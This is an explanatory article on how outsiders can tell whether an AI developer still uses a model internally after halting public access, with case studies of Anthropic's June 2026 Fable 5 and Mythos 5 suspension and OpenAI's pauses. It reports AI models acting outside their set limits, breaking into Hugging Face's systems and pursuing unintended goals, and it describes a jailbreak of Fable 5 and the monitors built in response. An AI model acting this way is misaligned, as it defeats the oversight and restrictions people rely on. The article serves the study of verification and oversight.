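# Detecting continued internal use of an AI system after its public service is halted

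## What a public halt stops and what it leaves running

Detecting continued internal use means working out, from outside an organisation, whether it still runs an AI model that it has withdrawn from the public. A withdrawal can follow a government order, a safety scare or a deal between rivals. Consumers lose the chatbot, and paying customers lose their connection to the model. The developer's own staff may also lose access, or they may keep using the model.

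A public halt withdraws consumer and customer access to a model, whether or not the organisation keeps using it internally. A full halt stops all use, including by staff. Outside parties are those without routine access to the organisation's systems, such as rivals, regulators, other states, researchers and the public. They often have good reason to care which kind of halt has happened, but the two look the same to them on the day of the announcement.

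### One model, many users

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with the file and enough specialised chips can run the model. Running it to produce answers or actions, as opposed to training it, is called inference. When someone types a question into a chatbot, a server passes the text to a group of chips that have the weights in memory, the chips compute a reply, and the server sends it back. This doesn't change the weights. They aren't tied to the chatbot, so the developer can load copies onto other groups of chips and connect those to its API (the interface through which customers' software sends requests), to its own engineers' tools, or to a government agency.

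An AI system varies from one kind of user to another mostly in the software around its weights, such as account checks, filters that block dangerous requests, standing instructions, and permission to run code or open company files. A public halt closes that software to one class of user. It doesn't require changing the weights or the copies that serve other users.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has documented such an arrangement. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products, launched that June, that shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic's developer page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, lists five ways to access Fable 5: the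 company's own API, Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. The November announcement of the next versions, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that the model helped Anthropic's own engineers with software migrations before its release.

An outsider can check the public routes by opening an account, sending a request and seeing whether an answer comes back. Access for approved customers is harder to see, and an outsider usually learns of it only if the customer or the developer talks. Staff use is even harder to see. A reply on a public route shows that the service is up, but not which weights produced the reply. At launch, for example, Fable 5 passed queries on some topics to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed this and said it happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

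*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the signals that a public product produces: its arrival on the market, user reports, researchers' analyses, media coverage, and scrutiny from competitors. Kwon and Casper argue that a model used only by staff produces none of these, and that information leaves the company only when the company chooses to disclose it. (They also find three gaps in the regulations that might otherwise compel disclosure.) This seems right for routine signals but is probably too strong as a general rule, because staff talk and some of what they make with a model becomes public.

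### What counts as internal use

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization" (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). Internal use is a plainer name for this, and it can also cover an organisation that controls a model without having developed it, such as a military that holds its own copy.

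Because of the word "exclusively", the definition leaves out a developer's own use of a model while that model is on public sale, but covers the same activity on the same chips if staff continue it after the public service closes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by also counting staff versions of released models that have enhanced capabilities, expanded access or weaker safety filters. After a public halt, the two definitions cover nearly the same activity.

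Stix and colleagues describe internal access for all staff, for chosen teams, or for only a handful of people, such as the chief executive and the board. The user may also be another AI system, with or without a person overseeing it. After a halt, a company could therefore remove every employee's access and be technically correct in saying "no one here uses it" while the model keeps running inside an automated process that reviews code or grades experiments.

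Government customers are hard to classify because they are neither the public nor the developer. Stix and colleagues include government partners and outside testers among the select groups that might have privileged access to an internal model. That is reasonable, but it means an announcement could mislead without saying anything false. For example, a developer could close its chatbot and API, keep supplying the model under a defence contract, and describe the model as no longer available.

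### Withdrawn, idle or deleted

People who discuss halts tend to confuse three claims: that the public cannot use the model, that nobody uses it, and that it no longer exists. A model that no longer exists has no users, but a model closed to the public may still be used internally, and a model nobody uses may still exist. A company's statement that it has "taken the model offline" could mean any of the three.

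The distinction goes back at least to January 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued against developers' practice of centring their safety policies on testing before public release. Such testing makes sense for dangers that come from customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* described dangers that arise without them: thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, and the model may pursue goals its developers did not intend while it works on their systems. A footnote explains that taking a model off a public API ends the risk from outside users, while the risks from internal use end only when that use stops too. The weights remain after both steps, and without strong security somebody may steal them.

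Each claim also takes different work to make true. For the first, the developer has to close the public routes. For the second, it has to find and stop every job that calls the model, including evaluations, automated pipelines and partners' systems. Stix and colleagues note that some organisations appear to let staff fine-tune models (train them a little further for a particular purpose), which creates derivative versions that are hard to track. A developer might therefore honestly believe that a model is idle while one team runs one of these versions. An idle model can also come back into service as soon as someone loads the weights again, so the second claim can become false within a day. For the third, someone has to destroy every copy, including backups.

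### Reasons to stop only the public service

Research is the most discussed reason for continued internal use. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most expensive labour, and Stix and colleagues argue that a model able to do part of their work may become worth more inside the company than on sale. Selling it would also give competitors the same help, which is why Delaney and colleagues expect some reluctance to release such models.

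Developers also have a strategic motive to keep using a system internally. Kwon and Casper mention the use of internal models to optimise business strategy with a company's private information, and a developer would not want to interrupt that work when its public chatbot is halted.

The same capability can be a reason to withhold a model from the public and a reason to give it to defenders, as with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic had it in internal use from 24 February 2026, announced it six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners. The company did not plan a general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. That ability also made it valuable to people defending those systems.

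Mythos Preview and the older example of GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for about six months before its release, are both cases of a model being held back rather than withdrawn. They show that internal-only use is ordinary for an advanced model, but not that any particular organisation kept using a model after a halt. Whether a developer is likely to do so depends partly on the reason for the halt. It has good reason to keep using the model itself if a government objects to who the customers are, but if the model has been sabotaging the developer's work, a sensible company would stop staff use first.

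### When an observation counts as evidence

Suppose an outside party is weighing two hypotheses. Either the organisation has made a full halt, or it has made a public halt and its staff still use the model. An observation helps to choose between them only if its probability differs between the two. The measure of that difference is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation under a full halt, divided by its probability under continued internal use. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

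*odds of a full halt afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio*

The table starts from even odds, 1 to 1. Its figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured these probabilities for a real halt.

| Observation | Probability under a full halt | Probability if staff still use the model | New odds of a full halt | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public service is dead | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
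| Credible reports that the developer's engineers have gone back to an older model | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| No such reports | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| A leak that shows the model at work | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| No leak | 0.999 | 0.9 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |

The public service is certain to be down whether or not staff still use the model, so finding it down does not change the odds that they do. Repeating the check does not help, even if an investigator tries all five routes to a model from ten countries.

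Reports that the engineers have gone back to an older model are evidence of a full halt, because such reports would be likely after a full halt (probability 0.9) and unlikely otherwise (0.2). The ratio of these probabilities is 4.5, which turns even odds of a full halt into 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. Someone more suspicious, who started with odds of 1 to 9 for a full halt, would end at 1 to 2, or about 33%, on the same evidence. Two people can therefore interpret the same reports correctly and still disagree about what happened, if they started with different views of the organisation's motives.

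The figure of 0.2 assumes that the organisation is not trying to deceive anyone. If it knows that outsiders watch for this sign, it can tell its engineers to talk publicly about the old model while they use the new one. If that raises the probability under continued use from 0.2 to 0.8, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the reports become almost useless as evidence. Signs that are hard to fake remain more informative than signs that can be faked with public statements.

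Multiplying ratios is also easy to get wrong, because the signs must be independent. Starting from even odds, two independent signs with a ratio of 4.5 each would bring the odds to about 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%. But two newspaper reports that rely on the same anonymous engineer count as only one sign.

### Why the honest organisation has trouble too

In the table, a leak makes it almost certain that the organisation kept using the system, while the absence of a leak barely changes the odds. A longer silence is slightly stronger evidence of a full halt. If continued use carried a one-in-ten chance of a leak every month, and the months were independent, a year without a leak would raise the probability of a full halt from 50% to about 78%. The actual increase would be smaller, because an organisation that can keep the secret for one month can probably keep it for the next, so the months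 are not independent.

This lopsidedness has a long history in arms control. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, calls it the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it may need to supply a great deal of evidence of several kinds. It can give a convincing account of what one team does, but it is very hard to show that no other team exists at an undeclared site. A developer's claim that its staff have stopped using a model is also a negative claim.

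It is hard to tell from a distance whether a data centre is still running a withdrawn model. Harack and colleagues note that satellite images can reveal a data centre's rough scale, and other sources may indicate what hardware it contains, but general-purpose chips can run many different computations. A building that once served a chatbot could now be training a new model, renting its chips to a bank or running the withdrawn model for staff. They add that types of workload are difficult to tell apart even with substantial data on how the hardware is behaving, and even when nobody is hiding anything.

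Inspectors can check for undeclared use in three ways. First, the organisation declares its sites, machines and activities, which gives inspectors a finite list of concrete claims to check. Second, inspectors look for omissions and inconsistencies, which may expose a hidden site and may also discourage anyone from running one. Third, they count a finite resource, such as chips. If an organisation has 100,000 chips (an invented figure) and can account for the work of 97,000, at most 3,000 remain for undeclared work. This limits how much undeclared use is possible but doesn't rule it out. The limit is wrong if the count missed some chips, and 3,000 may be plenty for a model that only a few teams use.

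All of these methods require the organisation to open itself to outside scrutiny, and an innocent organisation may have reasons not to. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. One of their examples is Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. American investigators found no stockpiles of the banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, so his obstruction had been much weaker evidence of a current arsenal than it seemed.

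Company secrets also limit what the public can check. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to study how far AI was speeding up its research. The study did not concern a halt. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers. Much of that evidence was ambiguous even to the people who saw it. Outside readers had to rely on METR's judgement and its account of what was missing. If a similar team certified a full halt, the public might well have to take its word in the same way.

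When a developer has stopped all use of its model, the halted public service is no evidence of this, and an announcement is very little, since a developer that carried on in secret would publish the same one. The resulting doubt harms more than the developer's reputation. Harack and colleagues compare international agreements to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both hold back but each is tempted to cheat. Restraint lasts only if each can detect the other's cheating. A rival that cannot tell a full halt from a public one has to plan for the possibility that the model is still in use, so the honest developer gives up the use of its model and may get no restraint in return.

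## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide. Public records document the timing of the halt for customers almost to the minute, but they contain far less about what Anthropic's own staff did with the models during that time.

### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

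At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department placing both models under export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, described the order as suspending all access by foreign nationals, wherever they were, and announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

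The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026) describes both positions in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found a handful of minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

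The Commerce Department also worried about customers. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026), a report by Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, describes officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that the government thought some partners who had received Mythos were too closely linked to China. Neither concern applies to an American engineer using the model at Anthropic's offices, which raises the prior probability of continued internal use.

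Almost daily talks followed, which members of the US Senate (2026) described in a letter that August as "outside of public view". On Friday 26 June the department allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations, which Semafor put at more than 100 US institutions. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the general public on Wednesday 1 July, with a new filter that Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

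### What the order forbade inside the company

Anthropic's summary of the order differs slightly from the order itself, in a way that matters for internal use. According to the summary, the company had to suspend access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order itself, a letter that Bloomberg published on 16 June, required a licence for any export, reexport or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

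Anthropic could in principle have applied for permission for particular employees, but this would have been slow. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that each application covers one person, whom the company must keep away from the controlled work until it receives an answer. Anthropic could hardly ignore the requirement either, since the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

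"Foreign national" has a narrower meaning in this area of law than in everyday speech. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the term to a definition that excludes US citizens and lawful residents, and Rozenshtein likewise reads a control on the weights as covering only employees who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents. So under the order, a French engineer with a green card could keep using the models, but one on a temporary work visa could not. Kahn (2026) blurred this distinction on the first night, writing in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order included the company's "non-citizen employees", a phrase that would also cover green card holders.

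Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. It is doubtful that a model releases any technology by answering a prompt. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that a user never sees the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, as the basis for the department's earlier position that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

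Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay find that the order has a much stronger legal basis when applied to employees who handle the weights themselves. Outsiders could not see the order's effects on those employees, whereas its legal basis was weakest for the customers whose loss of access made the news. One of those customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. A company facing criminal penalties would be unwise to rely on doubts about the order's legal basis, so they probably made little difference to what Anthropic allowed in June.

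Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the new letter, which on 26 June ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the approved organisations, their foreign employees, and "Anthropic's foreign national employees". The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees therefore needed no licence to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed one to use Fable 5.

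The table shows how the two letters apply to uses that Anthropic might have had for the models. "Not forbidden" describes only the terms of the letters and is not evidence that anyone used a model that way.

| Internal use | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens and permanent residents use either model inside the United States | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Other foreign staff use Mythos 5 | Licence needed | Not forbidden |
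| Other foreign staff use Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| American staff working abroad use either model | Probably needs a licence | Unclear |
| Automated jobs run in the United States, and only American staff maintain them | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Automated jobs run in the United States, and foreign staff help to maintain them | Doubtful | Doubtful for Fable 5 |
| American staff pass a model's answers to foreign colleagues | Doubtful | Doubtful |

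The letter controlled exports by destination as well as by person, and it covered sending the models anywhere outside the United States. If remote use counts as an export, as the department seems to have assumed, an American employee who connected from London would also have needed a licence. Anthropic's summary mentions only foreign nationals and omits the restriction on destinations.

Whether the order covered automated jobs depends on how much ordinary engineering work it included, which is unclear. Mayer Brown thinks a broad reading could cover internal operations in which foreign employees develop or maintain AI infrastructure. On a narrower reading, the department was concerned with the models' ability to help with cyberattacks, not with foreign engineers who kept the servers running.

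The letter controlled the models and did not mention individual outputs, so an American employee could arguably have sent Fable 5's outputs to a foreign colleague. But *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that some outputs of advanced models may themselves be controlled technology, whatever the status of the model. A cautious company would have had to check which outputs its staff were sharing, and with whom.

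### No account of what the staff did

The order left American staff in the United States free to use both models throughout the eighteen days. It is not known whether they did. There is nothing about it in Anthropic's statement of 12 June, its redeployment post, or the reports of the suspension in Axios, Semafor, Fortune and Dawn (the last from Reuters). An account may exist elsewhere, such as in the paperwork for Anthropic's share sale or in a later safety document.

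Anthropic's statement is unclear about whether its own staff also lost access. Anthropic wrote that it had to disable the models for "all our customers" and that it was removing access "for all users". An engineer at Anthropic who writes code with Claude is a user but not a customer. The statement therefore announced a full halt if "users" included staff, but only a public one if the word meant customers. The second reading seems a little more natural because the notice goes on to apologise to customers for the disruption, but this is weak evidence.

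Anthropic's explanation for the worldwide shutdown, that it could not tell in real time which users were foreign nationals, also fits customers better than staff. An employer can look up which employees need a visa to work, so Anthropic could have complied with the order by blocking only its foreign staff. Blocking all staff would also have complied, and Anthropic had good reasons to do so. Turning a model off altogether is quicker than sorting people into groups, colleagues share tools and results, and a mistake could have led to prosecution.

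*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* comes closest to describing access inside Anthropic. It states that the global suspension included preventing the company's own foreign employees from accessing the models, but does not mention American employees.

Anthropic did disclose one kind of work it did during the suspension, repairing the safeguards. It reviewed Amazon's report with the government, checked whether other models could reproduce the findings, and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards.

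Most of this work could have been done without running Fable 5, so it does not prove that the model was running in the laboratory. Anthropic could compare other models with the results already in Amazon's report. Engineers can train a classifier on stored requests and answers, which Anthropic had because it required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days. Testing the finished filter together with the model would have required running Fable 5, and Anthropic did not say whether anyone did this before the controls ended. If someone did, the halt was not quite complete, but a few test runs would be far more limited than engineers using the model in their daily work.

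Rozenshtein had warned on 15 June that a control on the weights might lock out some of the researchers needed for the repair. The exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees eleven days later would have eased that problem, but permission can come well before use. When the approved partners received permission, a spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic was still "working to provision the approved set of providers". Fable 5 likewise stayed off until the day after the controls on it ended.

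### What outsiders could observe

Outside parties had plenty to look at during those weeks, but nearly all of it had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Failed requests and service notices were the easiest evidence to find. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) reproduces a notice from the web hosting company Netlify that requests to Fable 5 were failing on the morning of 13 June. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) copies Anthropic's status notice, which lists two affected services, the Claude website and the API. The notice is timestamped 12:50am on 13 June, apparently in universal time. That would be 8:50pm on 12 June in the eastern United States, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service told its customers Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in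 all regions.

All of this was equally likely whether or not Anthropic's staff still had the models, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A public status page would have no entry for a tool that only employees use. Such notices aren't a reliable guide to the public halt either. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned.

Anthropic's public statements do not mention cutting off its own staff, which is weak evidence that they kept access. A company that had cut off its staff might have said so, to show how seriously it took the order. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic would have mentioned this with a probability of 20% after a full halt, and never otherwise. The likelihood ratio for its silence would then be 0.8, and someone who began at even odds would put the probability of a full halt at about 44%. That is a small change, and the order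 gave Anthropic no particular reason to discuss its American staff.

The leaked letters were the most informative documents available, but they show what the government allowed, not whether Anthropic's staff kept using the models. Lutnick signed the first letter before any halt had begun, so its text cannot depend on what staff did afterwards. The letter of 26 June explicitly exempts Anthropic's foreign employees, which suggests that someone in the company or the government expected them to use Mythos 5 from then on. This is weak evidence about the previous two weeks, because Anthropic would have wanted the exemption just as much whether all its staff had been without the model or only the foreign ones.

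Journalists also obtained some of the staff's messages. According to NDTV's summary of a New York Times report, the White House gave executives less than 90 minutes to remove the models, and managers kept changing their explanations to staff. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. Another asked what colleagues were telling clients. None of the quoted messages is about staff losing access to the models. Engineers who had just lost their best tool would probably have complained, so the lack of complaints might count slightly against a full halt. But reporters quoted only a few of a great many messages, and those were about the quarrel with the government, so the likelihood ratio of a full halt to continued internal use can't be far below 1.

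A rumour about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, shows how little outsiders knew. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, people claimed online that he could not use Anthropic's models because he was not American. He has a green card, so the order did not apply to him. Anthropic declined to confirm details about individual staff. The order's mention of foreign employees was enough to start the rumour whatever access he had, so the ratio is again about 1.

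The terms of the order would also have made reports of engineers returning to an older model weaker evidence of a full halt. Anthropic's foreign staff had to stop using the two models, so some engineers would have gone back to older ones even if their American colleagues had kept using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An outside party would have needed to know which engineers the reports described and their citizenship or residency status.

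### Partners who kept the older Mythos

Even outside Anthropic, the halt was incomplete. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* relays a Bloomberg report that some early partners kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, give a similar figure for the firms with access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and name Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cisco among them.

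The claim that the partners retained access to the older preview model comes from a single news report, but it is consistent with two independent documents. The letter of 12 June applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" and did not mention the preview. Anthropic announced the same evening that access to all its other models would continue.

The withdrawal of Mythos 5 seems to have been complete for customers until 26 June, but access continued to a closely related model that could also find and exploit unknown software flaws. A rival state that read about the shutdown and concluded that American companies had lost this ability for two weeks would have been wrong.

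Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February, and the order did not stop any of them, including foreign employees, from continuing to use it. This makes it harder to detect use of the newer models from their results. Suppose that on 20 June somebody had published a batch of previously unknown browser flaws that only a very capable Claude model could plausibly have found. The flaws might have come from a partner using Mythos Preview, from Anthropic staff using the same model, or from American staff at Anthropic using Mythos 5. All three uses would have been lawful, and an outsider would have had no obvious way to tell which had occurred.

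## OpenAI's pause of a model that only its staff used

On 20 July 2026, less than three weeks after Fable 5 returned to the public, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped its own staff from using a model that the public had never had access to. ChatGPT and its other products ran as before. In August it announced that it was also slowing work on Astra, a model it had not yet released. Almost everything outsiders know about the pause or the slowdown comes from OpenAI.

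### From first use to restored access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that could work unattended for very long periods. The company allowed limited, monitored use by staff. To complete its tasks, the model sometimes acted outside the limits set for it, in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model further. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole session, not just single actions, and can pause the session. OpenAI then restored limited access.

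OpenAI paused staff access to the model, but the model still ran at least some of the time. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on, and described several minor things the model did during those replays. The pause was therefore not a full halt, although it may have looked like one to the researchers who lost access. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, described OpenAI as taking the model "offline", which is a little too strong.

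The only exact date in the post is its publication date. OpenAI wrote that it had announced the model's best-known result, the disproof of a conjecture in geometry, "about two months ago", and that it had begun to restore access "several weeks ago". It did not say when staff first used the model, when the pause began, how long it lasted or which day access returned.

If "several weeks" means three to six, staff got the model back between about 8 and 29 June. The start is harder to date because OpenAI didn't say whether the pause came before or after the mathematical announcement. If it came after, it lasted about six weeks at most, but OpenAI could have announced the result while its researchers were locked out. The pause may also have overlapped with Anthropic's suspension. A rival comparing the two companies in mid-June would have known that Anthropic's customers had lost Fable 5, but not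 that OpenAI's staff might be without one of their strongest models.

### What an outsider could have noticed

The model had no customers, so pausing it caused no failed requests, status notices or complaints. Checks on OpenAI's public products would therefore have had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they would have given no evidence about whether the model was still in use. One of the model's unwanted actions had left a public trace on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but the trace showed only that the model had been running, not when it stopped.

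No report of the pause seems to have appeared before OpenAI's own, and later coverage added little. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) retold OpenAI's post two days later without a second source. Mowshowitz quotes the closest thing to another witness, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon". Roon wrote that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this hurt its internal progress. The comment is useful for understanding how staff felt, but it also came from inside OpenAI, after the announcement.

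The post is decent evidence that some pause took place. Publishing it meant admitting that a model had got round its restrictions, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI kept it off the official account because it might look like self-promotion. If, for illustration, OpenAI had a 30% chance of publishing such a post after pausing the model and a 1% chance without a pause, the likelihood ratio would be 30, and someone who began at even odds would end up about 97% confident that a pause took place.

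The post is much weaker evidence that the pause was complete. OpenAI would have published nearly the same text if one team had kept its access or a forgotten automated job had kept calling the model, and the company might not have known about either.

OpenAI had trouble of this kind a few days later. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model chiefly responsible was also one that only staff used. (It is unclear whether it was the model from the July post; Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treats the two incidents as separate.) OpenAI then tried to shut that model down altogether, and the technical report that OpenAI later published on the intrusion gives the dates:

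- By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using that family of models were shut down.
- On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference related to the model, and did the same for models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) from the same family, which had been handling a small amount of traffic.

The first two entries aren't fully consistent, since a complete shutdown on 23 July should have left nothing to stop two days later. The first report may have been premature or covered fewer jobs.

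On 29 July, Fortune (2026) relayed OpenAI's statement that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access, and guessed that OpenAI might have slowed or stopped research in the area. The statement may well have been true of that model, because the leftover checkpoint was a related one. But even with full access to its own systems and strong reasons to act quickly, OpenAI took six days from the first report of a complete shutdown to deal with the last running version it has disclosed. An outsider relying on the company's statements during those six days could not have identified that version any sooner.

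### What stopped in August, and what went on

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security requirements and paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them, but let the others continue.

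Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, described how the slowdown was ending. The table combines these accounts with Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which reported that other research and work on customer products had continued.

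| Activity | What OpenAI reported | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running advanced models in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Paused immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Job by job, no dates given |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused for two weeks | No exact date given |
| The largest reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August | 28 August |
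| Astra work below the new security standard | Paused on 7 August; a "significant number" of jobs still paused on 18 August | No date given |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still held back on 1 September | Not by 1 September |
| Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Continued under stricter controls | Did not stop altogether |
| Other research and customer products | Continued | Did not stop |

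OpenAI's written accounts are fairly clear that this was a selective slowdown. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, quotes a spokesperson explaining that the release was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". Taken literally, that contradicts OpenAI's posts. The posts are probably more reliable, since they are more detailed and less flattering to the company, and the spokesperson was probably speaking casually. Still, a reader who saw only the quotation would have thought that OpenAI had come close to a full halt.

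Even the written accounts leave some doubt about whether the largest run had started before the pause. On 18 August, OpenAI called it the "largest planned" run, as if it had not begun, but on 1 September it wrote that it had "restarted" the run. The difference would matter to anyone looking for physical signs of a pause, because a pause would free many chips only if the run had already started.

### Who could have checked

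The closest thing to outside confirmation came from a White House official, who told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This confirms that OpenAI told the government about a delay, but not that any training stopped, and the official did not claim to have checked.

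Axios also reported that OpenAI engineers had discussed a slowdown earlier that week at Black Hat, a security conference. One engineer, Michael Dalton, told the audience that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The remarks came before the Astra announcement, so they did not simply repeat it, but they still came from OpenAI's staff. Two later reports, Forlini's account of 18 August and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), agree about what stayed paused, but both drew on the same OpenAI briefing and so count as one source.

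The delay to Astra's release was no easier for outsiders to check than a pause in training. OpenAI put the delay at "a certain number of weeks" but had not announced a release date, so when Astra came out on 3 September, they could not tell whether it was late.

OpenAI did invite three outsiders, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. Many Astra jobs were paused during the last visit, on 15 and 16 August. But the investigators were studying why the models had behaved as they did in July, and most of their evidence was from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies or checking the claims in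 the company's own report. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from what they published.

The three independent experts could not query the deactivated model either. They relied on OpenAI for the claim that its own researchers had also lost access. They spent days inside the company during a slowdown and had access to over a thousand internal transcripts, but nobody had asked them to check whether anything had been switched off, and they did not.

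OpenAI promised outside testing of Astra by government agencies and safety organisations. Those tests were to measure what the model could do, and a tester cannot tell from a copy of Astra which training runs the company has stopped.

### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed both pauses, though no government had ordered either. It could have kept quiet about the first with little risk, because nobody outside the company seems to have suspected anything. That makes the July post more credible than a statement made under pressure. OpenAI had more to gain from the August announcements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the 18 August announcement came days after Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI might therefore have wanted its slowdown to sound bigger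 than it was, but if it had only wanted to impress, it probably would not have listed so much work that was still going on.

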